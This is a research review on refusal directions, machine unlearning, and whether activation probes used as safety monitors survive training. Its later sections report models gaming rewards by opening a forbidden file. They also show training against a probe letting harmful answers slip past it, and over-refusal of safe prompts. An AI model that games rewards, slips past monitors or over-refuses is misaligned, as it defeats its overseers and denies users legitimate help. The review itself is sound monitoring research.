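Real models behave much like the example. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals of hate speech and replies to incomplete questions and to requests the model can't fulfil. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions were 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6). Yet adding any one of the eleven made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. Which direction was added mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, one made the model stress that it isn't human, while another made it say it didn't understand.

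If eleven distinct directions each suffice, showing that a direction is sufficient doesn't identify the mechanism. The directions may have in common the final choice between refusing and complying. That choice has only two outcomes, so it can look one-dimensional however the model reaches it. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, had suggested that safety training teaches little more than this choice and a few stock refusals. The interventions are consistent with that idea but don't establish it for models in general. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats them as causal evidence only within the tested model families.

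The strength of the interventions is another limitation. A model pushed into refusing nearly everything no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so its answers can't show how it normally tells them apart. To explain that, a direction would have to predict whether the model refuses a request at its ordinary activations, including when the request is harmless but sounds alarming.

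Joad and colleagues applied SAEs at the token just before the answer to look for the underlying structure. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features for particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Each refusal direction was roughly a different mixture of these features. Someone who monitored only a refusal direction could see how close a model was to refusing, but not which features were responsible.

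## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it from the output

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. If a probe can still recover the material after unlearning, that is evidence that only the model's answers changed, but only if the probe does worse on a model that never had the material.

Yong and colleagues compare unlearned networks with networks retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. They define output forgetting as a match between the two networks' outputs on both the forgotten data and the remaining data. Representational forgetting also requires their activations to match, and the unlearned network's activations to have moved away from the original network's as they would have under retraining. Networks retrained with different random seeds differ from one another, so the standard is a range rather than a single network.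 Many other studies use a cruder test of output forgetting, checking only whether accuracy on the forgotten data falls to zero.

### How three methods suppress text

Gradient ascent lowers the log probability of the unwanted text. A log probability has no lower limit, so this training keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the text, and can wreck the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the DPO loss term for the rejected response, $-\log \sigma(-\beta\, d(y))$, where $d(y)$ is now the log probability of the text minus its value before unlearning. Training pushes this log probability down with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\beta\, d(y))$, which starts at 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.007 when the log probability has dropped by 50, so the training largely stops by itself.

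Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and minimises

$$\|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2,$$

where $x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to retain, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $h_0$ gives the original model's activations. If the first term reached zero, all hazardous text would have the same activations at that layer, and no probe there could tell one passage from another. In practice some differences remain, and a probe can amplify small differences.

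Gradient ascent and NPO, like DPO, constrain only the outputs.

### Image classifiers that stop naming a class

Gao and colleagues trained image classifiers and then used several methods to make them unlearn one class. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer activations, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. They also assigned each image to the class whose average activation was nearest. The table shows the percentage of test images from the forgotten class that each approach classified correctly. Results are averaged over ten choices of forgotten class for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

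| Network | Own output, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Nearest average, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 85.2 |
| Random labels for the class | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 79.0 |
| SalUn (random labels, selected weights only) | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 77.8 |
| UNSIR (damage with noise, then repair) | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 73.6 |
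| SCRUB (diverge from the original on the class) | 0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus ordinary training) | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 67.2 |
| SVD (edit weights directly) | 0 | 61.8 | 34.5 | 67.0 |

A network can stop predicting a class even though its activations still distinguish that class from others. Suppose the average activations of three classes point 120 degrees apart, and the last layer scores each class by how far an activation lies along that class's direction. An image of class 1 scores 1 for class 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. If unlearning reverses the weights for class 1, the image scores −1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network no longer predicts class 1 for it. Images of class 2 still score highest for class 2 (1, against 0.5 for class 1). The activations haven't changed, so a probe refitted to them does as well as before.

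Gao and colleagues proved that a form of gradient ascent leads to nearly this solution if the class averages are spread evenly and stay fixed. In their experiments, the weights for the forgotten class did move out of alignment with its average activation. When they let each method change only the last layer, which left the original representation intact, the CIFAR-10 networks still passed the usual output test. They named the forgotten class at most 0.01 percent of the time and got over 93 percent of other images right.

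An even smaller change can hide a class from the output. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each class score, and lowering a class's bias makes the model less likely to choose that class. This resembles the misplaced thresholds between "yes" and "no" in language models. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) found in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* that several methods had made the forgotten class's bias strongly negative.

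The problem also occurs with large datasets. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and every unlearned network's activations stayed more similar to the original network's than to a retrained network's.

### Saliency maps after unlearning

There is very little evidence on whether unlearning changes saliency maps. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares GradCAM heatmaps from original, unlearned and retrained networks for a few example images. For a bird from the forgotten class, unlearning made the map more diffuse, and both the unlearned and the retrained network classified the bird as a cat. For a car, the map became more structured along the edges and looked more like the retrained network's. For a ship the network was meant to retain, the map still highlighted the hull.

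A few pictures can't establish a general effect. More importantly, a changed GradCAM map would not show that unlearning had removed anything. GradCAM weights a late layer's activations by how strongly they affect a class score, which depends on the last layer. In the three-class example, flipping the sign of the last layer's weights for class 1 would make every positive contribution to that class's map negative without changing the activations.

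### "A probe can still read it, so it was never removed"

The inference from a successful probe to failed unlearning has the following steps:

1. A probe on the unlearned model's activations can identify the forgotten material.
2. It could not do so unless the model had kept something that it learned from the forgotten data.
3. What the model kept is the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.
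4. Therefore unlearning hid the knowledge and did not remove it.

The first premise is true of most of the networks in the table. The second is false for the retrained network, which never saw the forgotten class, yet the probe still reached 77 percent accuracy on it on CIFAR-10. A network that learns to recognise cats, deer and horses picks up features such as fur and legs that also help to separate dogs. The probe then learns from labelled images of dogs how to combine these features. On CIFAR-100, the probe was more accurate on the retrained network than on the original or any of the unlearned ones.

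Prior training can make this effect stronger. Gao and colleagues also used vision transformers, a different network design, pretrained on ImageNet. When these were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 without three of its classes, probes still identified those classes about 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in the network fine-tuned on all ten. Any unlearning method would appear to fail in this setting if judged only by the raw probe score.

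Evidence of leftover knowledge is therefore a higher probe score than that of a network that never had the knowledge. Both networks have to be measured with the same probe, as two studies of the same network design and dataset show. The retrained baseline scored 77 percent for Gao and colleagues but 45 percent for Yong and colleagues, who trained their probe differently and forgot only one class. SCRUB scored 75 percent in the first study and 46 percent in the second, but it was close to the baseline in both, 3 points below it in the first and 1 point above it in the second. UNSIR exceeded the baseline by 8 points in the first study and 9 in the second, although it had badly damaged the network in the second.

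Some methods do leave a large excess. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of five images from the forgotten class and tested whether other images of that class lay closest to this average. They included an untrained network, to show how much one can do with the raw texture of the images:

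| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random labels, randomly chosen weights | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Random labels, all weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the unlearned networks exceeded the retrained one by about 52 points, although none of them output the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, there was no clear excess, but this doesn't show that unlearning worked, because the test had little power to detect remaining knowledge. Even the retrained network was only 3 points above the untrained one.

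(SalUn is short for "saliency unlearning", but the saliency in question is a ranking of weights by their gradients, not a map of an image. Habbati and colleagues found that weights chosen at random worked equally well.)

### Different from a retrained network in other ways

A probe measures only whether a class is separable, so Yong and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of the activations. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the similarities between images in one network's activations match those in another's. Rotating all the activations doesn't change the score. The table shows their results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The last column is the average CKA with ten retrained networks, computed on images of that class.

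| Network | Own output, forgotten class | Own output, other classes | Probe, forgotten class | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 0.44 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 54.2% | 0.02 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 70.2% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.63 |
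| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 74.7% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 83.4% | 0.63 |

CKA between pairs of retrained networks mostly ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. All seven unlearned networks scored below that range, and an additional retrained network scored within it, so the mismatch is larger than the usual variation between training runs.

But a network can differ from the retrained networks without retaining more knowledge of the forgotten class. By CKA, SCRUB is further from the retrained networks than the original network is, yet a probe can identify the forgotten class no more easily than it can after retraining. The probe identifies the class most easily in POUR-P, which is one of the closest to the retrained networks by CKA. (Both POUR methods were designed to change representations and not just outputs.) Amnesiac's CKA of only 0.09 shows that its activations are arranged very differently,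 but not that they contain more of the forgotten class. The CKA results are good evidence that these methods don't reproduce retraining, but the probe results are more relevant to whether knowledge of the class remains.

How low a probe score should be depends on the aim of unlearning. If the aim is to remove the effect of someone's data, a score far below the retrained baseline is a discrepancy too. If it is to prevent a network from recognising something, a lower score is better, and even retraining may not lower it enough. Gao and colleagues tried to go further by tying each class's output weights to its average activation, so that unlearning could not succeed by changing those weights alone. With this constraint, three of five methods had lower probe accuracy than the retrained network on CIFAR-10. UNSIR's probe accuracy fell to 31 percent, but the network still output the forgotten class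 13 percent of the time.

### Language models and free-form answers

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 earlier papers on unlearning in language models, of which only two had tested for knowledge in the activations. It examines a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On easy questions with two possible answers, probes found the right answer as often in this model as in the original. This is the first premise of the argument above, but the study had no baseline for the second. A model never trained on the books might also get some easy questions right, and such a model is hard to build because so much other text discusses the books.

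Multiple-choice questions can also miss knowledge that a model still has. A model can fail one just by ranking a few options wrongly at the single position where it chooses between them. For example, unlearning might leave the name of a chemical in the activations but disrupt the step that matches the name to option C. A probe trained to predict the letter would then fail, but a probe that produces the answer word by word might still recover the name.

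Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* A language model's decoder is the matrix that converts final-layer activations into a score for every token. For each layer, they trained a new decoder, starting from the model's own, to produce the answers the model was meant to forget from that layer's activations. They trained each decoder on 80 percent of the examples to be forgotten and tested it on the rest.

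| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model's own output | Layer decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors | Relatively successful forgetting | More forgotten answers than in the output, for almost all methods |
| MUSE-News | News passages, and questions about the news | Almost no word-for-word repetition | Substantial repetition from several layers, and better answers than the output from the last layers |
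| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology | Scores near zero for NPO and two other methods | Substantial hazardous content |

In one example from MUSE-News, the correct answer was the year 2005. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28 (the last is layer 31) produced 2005.

RMU's results depend heavily on the test format. RMU had looked better than NPO on the multiple-choice version of WMDP, where accuracy was 31.2 percent with RMU and 42.5 percent with NPO, and random guessing gives 25 percent. Earlier linear probes had also suggested that RMU removed the information at every layer. But free-form decoding revealed more information with RMU than with NPO.

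Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model can hide information completely from its output. Suppose that moving the final activations along some direction adds the same amount to every token's score. As in the saliency-map example, where the same function was added to every class score, this leaves the probabilities unchanged, however much the position along that direction reveals about the answer. If the direction also changes the scores by at most $\varepsilon$ beyond this shared amount, the information in the output is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the signal along that direction. Their lower bound on the information in the activations doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so training can hide the signal without weakening it. The theorem doesn't show that any particular method does this.

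They describe free-form decoding as strictly stronger than classification, but a decoder can learn things that the model doesn't know. For Llama-2-7B, such a decoder has about 131 million weights. TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author, so a random split will put some questions about an author in the training set and others in the test set. A decoder that learns an author's country from a training answer might use it to answer a test question. The judge used for WMDP also gives partial credit, which a decoder could earn with generally plausible biology.

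The main experiments compare the decoders with the original model and with each model's own output, but not with a model that never saw the material. That baseline would be fairly easy to produce for TOFU. TOFU's authors are invented, so one could fine-tune the same model without those 20 and train the same decoders on it. Without it, the results make leftover knowledge likely but don't show how much of the decoders' output came from the models.

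### Null controls for memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used more careful baselines. They collected texts that a model can recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each that it can't recite. They trained a probe to separate memorised texts from paraphrases on all pairs but one, then tested it on the remaining pair. To succeed, the probe had to detect something memorised texts have in common rather than the words of one text.

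The controls included shuffled labels, an untrained network, and a test specific to memorisation, which replaced the memorised texts with a second set of paraphrases. The probe then had to separate two kinds of text that the model had never memorised, and it still got about 80 percent right in the middle layers of Mistral-7B.

They subtract the score on this control from the score on memorised texts. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the difference averaged 0.32 across layers, compared with 0.19 in the untrained version, so more than half of the apparent signal didn't come from training. The untrained network's signal was strongest in the first layer and gone by the last. The trained model's signal peaked at 0.64 in layer 4, so the real evidence comes from the deeper layers.

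They then applied four unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. The table shows how much the memorised texts' log probability per token fell, what share of general language ability survived, and how accurate the probe was at the last layer.

| Method | Fall in log probability | Ability kept | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.2 | 2% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 39% | 0.929 |
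| RMU | 0.02 | 67% | 0.857 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 1.05 | 79% | 0.929 |

The unlearning methods had very different effects on the output but almost none on the probe's accuracy. The test used only seven memorised texts and seven paraphrases, so a score of 0.929 means 13 of 14 correct and 0.857 means 12. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and kept the best of five layers, 5 percent of the trials also reached 0.929. A single layer is less likely to reach that score by chance, so these results are somewhat stronger than the comparison suggests, but the sample is too small to show that nothing changed.

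A test with a much smaller network gives stronger evidence. The network had memorised nine secret strings, and Rupa and Andy trained it to imitate another network that had never memorised them. Afterwards it almost stopped producing the secrets but predicted other text as well as before. The probe scored 0.922 on the retrained network and at most 0.661 on the network it imitated. This difference of at least 0.26 is the kind of evidence needed for the second premise, because the two networks behave almost alike but only one had memorised the secrets.

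The third premise is still unresolved. This probe detects whether a text is memorised but doesn't identify its content. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the signal there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before. The direction is a trace of memorisation, but recitation hardly depends on it, so finding it after unlearning doesn't show that the model still holds the text in a usable form.

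### When the probe fails instead

A low probe score doesn't prove that unlearning removed the targeted knowledge and left the rest intact. The score may reflect general damage to the model, as with UNSIR in Yong and colleagues' experiment, where the probe's accuracy on the other classes was also only 24 percent. The information may also remain somewhere this probe doesn't test.

The second risk is greatest when training targets the probe. Rupa and Andy's unlearning method does this by shrinking the difference between memorised texts and paraphrases along the direction a probe uses at the last token. A new probe that averaged over all tokens still scored up to 0.955. When they extended the method to those averages, a linear probe's score fell to 0.548 at layer 3, but another kind of classifier still reached 0.789. Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose training a model against their layer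 decoders. A low score from those decoders would then be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

A probe's accuracy falling below chance does not prove that knowledge has been erased. After Rupa and Andy applied their method to Pythia-70M, one probe misclassified every held-out text, but reversing its answers would make it perfect. They therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher.

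However, leaving out one pair at a time can produce a score of zero even if no useful information remains. Suppose three memorised texts differ from their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, so the average difference is zero. A probe trained on the last two predicts a negative difference, which is wrong for the first. A probe trained on the first and either of the others predicts a positive difference, which is wrong for the remaining text. Reversing the answers makes all three right, but only because the differences sum to zero, and the reversed probe could do no better than chance on a fourth text. Distinguishing this from real leftover information would require testing the reversed probe on memorised texts used neither in the unlearning nor in fitting the probe.

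## Following one measurement through training

A developer can track how training changes a model by repeating one measurement at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a probe's score falls between two checkpoints, the model may have stopped representing the property the probe is meant to detect, or it may now represent that property in a form the probe doesn't fit. A steady or rising score can be just as ambiguous, because the model and the probe's fit to it can both change.

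### A direction that turns by 60 degrees

Suppose a model represents harmful and harmless prompts as two round clouds of activations, with equal noise in every direction. The distance between the centres of the clouds is 3 times the standard deviation of the noise, so $d'$, the sensitivity measure that Laubrock used for authorship, is 3. A probe's score depends only on the part of the activations that lies along the probe's own direction. If training turns the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ and changes nothing else, a fixed probe gets

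$$d'_{\text{fixed}} = d' \cos\theta, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'_{\text{fixed}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

| Angle of the turn | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ of the fixed probe | 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| AUROC of the fixed probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| AUROC of a refitted probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

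A 60-degree rotation halves the fixed probe's $d'$ and lowers its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86, but a refitted probe shows no drop in either measure. The fixed probe's drop is a metric artifact, since the model separates the two kinds of prompt as well as before.

However, the angle alone doesn't determine how much the fixed probe loses. Suppose training keeps the original difference between the centres, (3, 0), and adds a new difference at right angles to it, so the total is (3, 5.2). The line has again turned by 60 degrees, but the fixed probe still has a $d'$ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98, while a refitted probe has a $d'$ of 6. The cosine of the angle is the fixed probe's $d'$ divided by the refitted probe's, and it can fall because training added a difference that only the refitted probe uses. Similarly, in the earlier example of a refusal direction that turned by 72 degrees, a probe for harm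 would have lost nothing.

AUROC also doesn't reflect some score shifts that matter to anyone using a probe as an alarm. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve of constant width, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause that rise.

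The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study and required no new labels. In one model that Shire and Kim fine-tuned themselves, safety-oriented training changed the rates at the old threshold more than the same amount of general training did.

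### Five levels of monitoring

A claim that a property "remains monitorable" depends on what the monitor is allowed to change. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish five levels. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Each level gives up one more part of the original monitor, which is assumed to be a linear probe:

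| Level | What may change | What a failure shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probe | Nothing | This probe no longer separates the examples well | Whether a new probe would, and whether the model's behaviour has changed |
| Linear refit | The probe's direction | The new linear probe can't find the property in this layer | Whether it is there in a nonlinear form, or whether more labels would help |
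| Nonlinear refit | The direction and the kind of probe | The property may be missing from this layer | Whether it is in another layer, or in a form too complex for this probe |
| Another layer | The above and the layer | The probes can't find the property in any layer tested | Whether all of the probes missed it |
| Another model | Everything | A separate model can't detect the property in the input or output | What the first model represents |

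If a separate model judges an answer to be harmful, that is evidence about the answer, but not about whether anyone could detect harm in the activations of the model that wrote it.

An experiment with image classifiers shows how much the choice of level matters. Fel and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds and tried to stop it from relying on the background. One method removed linear traces of the background at a middle layer. At that layer, the original probe direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe with 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. Someone who tested only linear probes at the middle layer would have concluded that the network had lost nearly all information about the background.

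Training against a detector can move a property to a new direction, give it a nonlinear form, or remove it from the layer. Fel and colleagues don't claim that this list is complete. They call the detector's failure "circumvention" and avoid words that suggest an intention to hide. Gradient descent can produce this failure simply because the task still rewards the information that the penalty discourages.

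### Training on a probe's score

Preference training need not damage a probe much. Fel and colleagues used three methods to train two chat models to give fewer harmful answers. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The first method, DPO, used pairs of answers ranked by an automatic judge. The second lowered a probe's score directly by adjusting the weights that produce the activations the probe measures. In the third, a frozen copy of the original model processed the answers, and the probe's score on the copy's activations supplied the reward. That score affected which answers training reinforced but put no direct pressure on the new model's activations.

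The table gives an automatic judge's harm score (0 to 1) for answers to unfamiliar harmful prompts, and the AUROC of the original probe.

| Training | Harm, Mistral | Original probe, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Original probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Through the probe's score | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

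DPO made the model's answers much less harmful but hardly affected the probe's results. These findings are compatible because the probe was tested on the same labelled answers at every checkpoint, not on the model's new answers. The test measures whether the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, which it can do regardless of what it writes.

Training through the probe's score, by contrast, made the original probe much less accurate. A refitted linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, so most of the fall came from the mismatch between the old probe and the new model. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while refitted probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

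Fel and colleagues isolated the cause in a further experiment. They started with training that put no direct pressure on the monitored activations, then added the loss from the original probe. That probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral, and by 0.10 to 0.74 on Llama. They ran each setting only once, so a difference of 0.01 means little, but the larger falls appeared in both models.

The angle was again a poor predictor of the original probe's performance. On Mistral, training with the reward from a frozen copy turned the harmfulness direction by about 50 degrees. If noise were equal in all directions, that would have lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to about 0.77, but it fell only to 0.84.

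The same contrast between fixed and refitted probes appears in reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates. Penalties based on an internal score nearly eliminated file opening.

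When training passed gradients through that score, however, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones) fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.5. A refitted probe still reached 0.97 to 0.98. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of the fall may reflect a shift in the scores rather than a decline in how well the probe ranks forbidden actions against permitted ones.

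Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, was a milder case. DPO made OLMo-3-7B more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected, even though an automatic judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1 percent of the training data. Fel and colleagues prevented the increase by penalizing how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, more than tripling its error, but a refitted probe remained perfect throughout.

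The penalty was meant to reduce the model's reliance on sycophancy while leaving the concept in its activations, so only the model's behaviour, not the refitted probe, could show whether the training had worked.

### Two meanings of "preserved"

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained the same two kinds of model through probes and reported that the models could still be monitored. They tested this by training new linear probes on the finished models. This is a different measurement from the one that fell to 0.64 and 0.52, so the results need not conflict. For harmfulness, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, which they studied in Qwen3-14B, the new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

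Fel and colleagues used Libon and colleagues' method for the "through the probe's score" row in the table, and their refitted probes gave nearly the same results. Both studies therefore found that the property remains linearly decodable. Their main conclusions differ because one tests whether a developer could build a new monitor, and the other also tests whether the old one still works.

When Libon and colleagues kept the training probe fixed, its loss went to zero, but the judge's harm score stayed above 0.40 for every model and kind of probe. The probe failed because the scores of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until both lay on the "safe" side of its threshold, although the two classes were still separable. A developer who counted only the probe's alarms would have concluded that the training had fully succeeded. When they instead updated the probe after every training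 step, harmful answers became much rarer.

The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. Two probes can have different weights and still separate the same examples, so this doesn't show that the model's representation of harm turned that far. Fel and colleagues measured the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers, which turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 on Llama.

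Refitted probes can also be less reliable on other texts. Libon and colleagues tested theirs on several collections, and most scores were close to those of the original models, but one fell from 0.97 to 0.91. On the prompts they used to measure honesty, even the original model's probe scored only 0.73, so a monitor's performance can be preserved and still be weak.

### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

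Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay. Such training may teach a model to pass the tool's checks without behaving better, and developers would then have no way to notice. For example, when Libon and colleagues trained a model against a fixed probe, the probe's loss reached zero while the model kept giving harmful answers.

Supporters of such training argue that training on outputs rewards answers that look good, and a capable model might learn to produce them without adopting the behaviour the developers want. Internal signals can also help with problems that are hard to find in the data. Filtering the preference data with a sycophancy probe reduced the problem only slightly, whereas the penalty on the model's reliance prevented the increase. In the number puzzles, discarding the attempts that opened the forbidden file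 stopped the cheating in only one of three runs.

Libon and colleagues answer the worry about lost oversight by pointing to their refitted probes, but refitting requires correctly labelled examples. People or automatic judges can label a harmful answer by reading it, and researchers can tell a model to lie and label the result. But nobody can label a deception that has gone unnoticed, and an internal monitor would be most valuable in such cases. The success of refitted probes on harmful text is therefore weaker evidence that they would detect unnoticed deception.

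Using a frozen copy of the model to supply the reward is a possible compromise, because it left the original probe almost intact. But the trained models refused 14 to 20 percent of safe prompts that sounded unsafe, compared with 2 to 10 percent for models trained through the probe. After long training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harm scores. Libon and colleagues saw a related problem with their method. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of responses to harmful prompts at the checkpoints they selected, and many responses were disrupted text, particularly on Mistral.

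Avoiding probes in training would not remove the risk entirely. Fel and colleagues note that developers already put indirect pressure on their monitors when they change a reward after observing a hack. They also leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and longest training runs. The evidence justifies more research on these methods, but a developer who has used a probe in training should not keep trusting it as a monitor unless new tests show that it still works.

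### Instruments carried from one model to another

Most training doesn't target a probe, so an existing probe may still work afterward. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The fixed truth probes in Du and colleagues' study transferred similarly well.

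Distillation turned directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt was long, by similar amounts, so the turn was not specific to safety. The distilled models also kept more separation than the equal-noise formula predicts. In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a refitted probe scored 0.881. For a turn of 35 degrees, the formula predicts a score of at most about 0.83 for the fixed probe, but it scored 0.875. Part of the turn may lie in directions the probe ignores, though Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on only four model families.

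Fixed probes can also understate an improvement. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, instruction tuning raised the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.926 with the fixed probe and to 0.951 with a refitted one. Thresholds were again less stable than rankings. The fixed probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled ones.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a fixed probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, did so in 43 percent. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived.

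The damage also depended on the property being probed. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8 percent for probes related to refusal. The refusal probes started near the maximum, where the same loss of sensitivity lowers AUROC less. That explains only part of the gap, because converting the median scores to $d'$ still gives a loss of roughly 31 percent for personal information and 8 percent for refusal.

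The choice of token may help explain why Duan and Tsatsos disagree. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. In Laubrock's experiments, fixed probes lost little accuracy on the tokens of a text. But at the last token of the prompt, even refitted probes became less accurate in four of the six model families, on at least one collection of texts. Tsatsos also selected a good layer for each model, while Duan included six fixed layers, some of which may have been more fragile. Nobody has yet varied these choices within a single comparison.

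Researchers can sometimes repair a fixed probe without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old coordinates. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that fixed probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that such a map restored their performance in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the worked example, in which the representation only rotates, is too simple. Repairing the probe's ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct alarm rate. In Shire and Kim's tests, one common kind of map never brought the false-alarm rate close to its target.

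In another of Dingeto's experiments, a training objective made newly fitted probes fail too, and Dingeto concluded that the information was gone. But these probes were linear, so the information could have survived in a nonlinear form. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed checkpoints through training on a coding reward, a fixed probe lost 0.15 in accuracy, and refitting recovered only about half of that.

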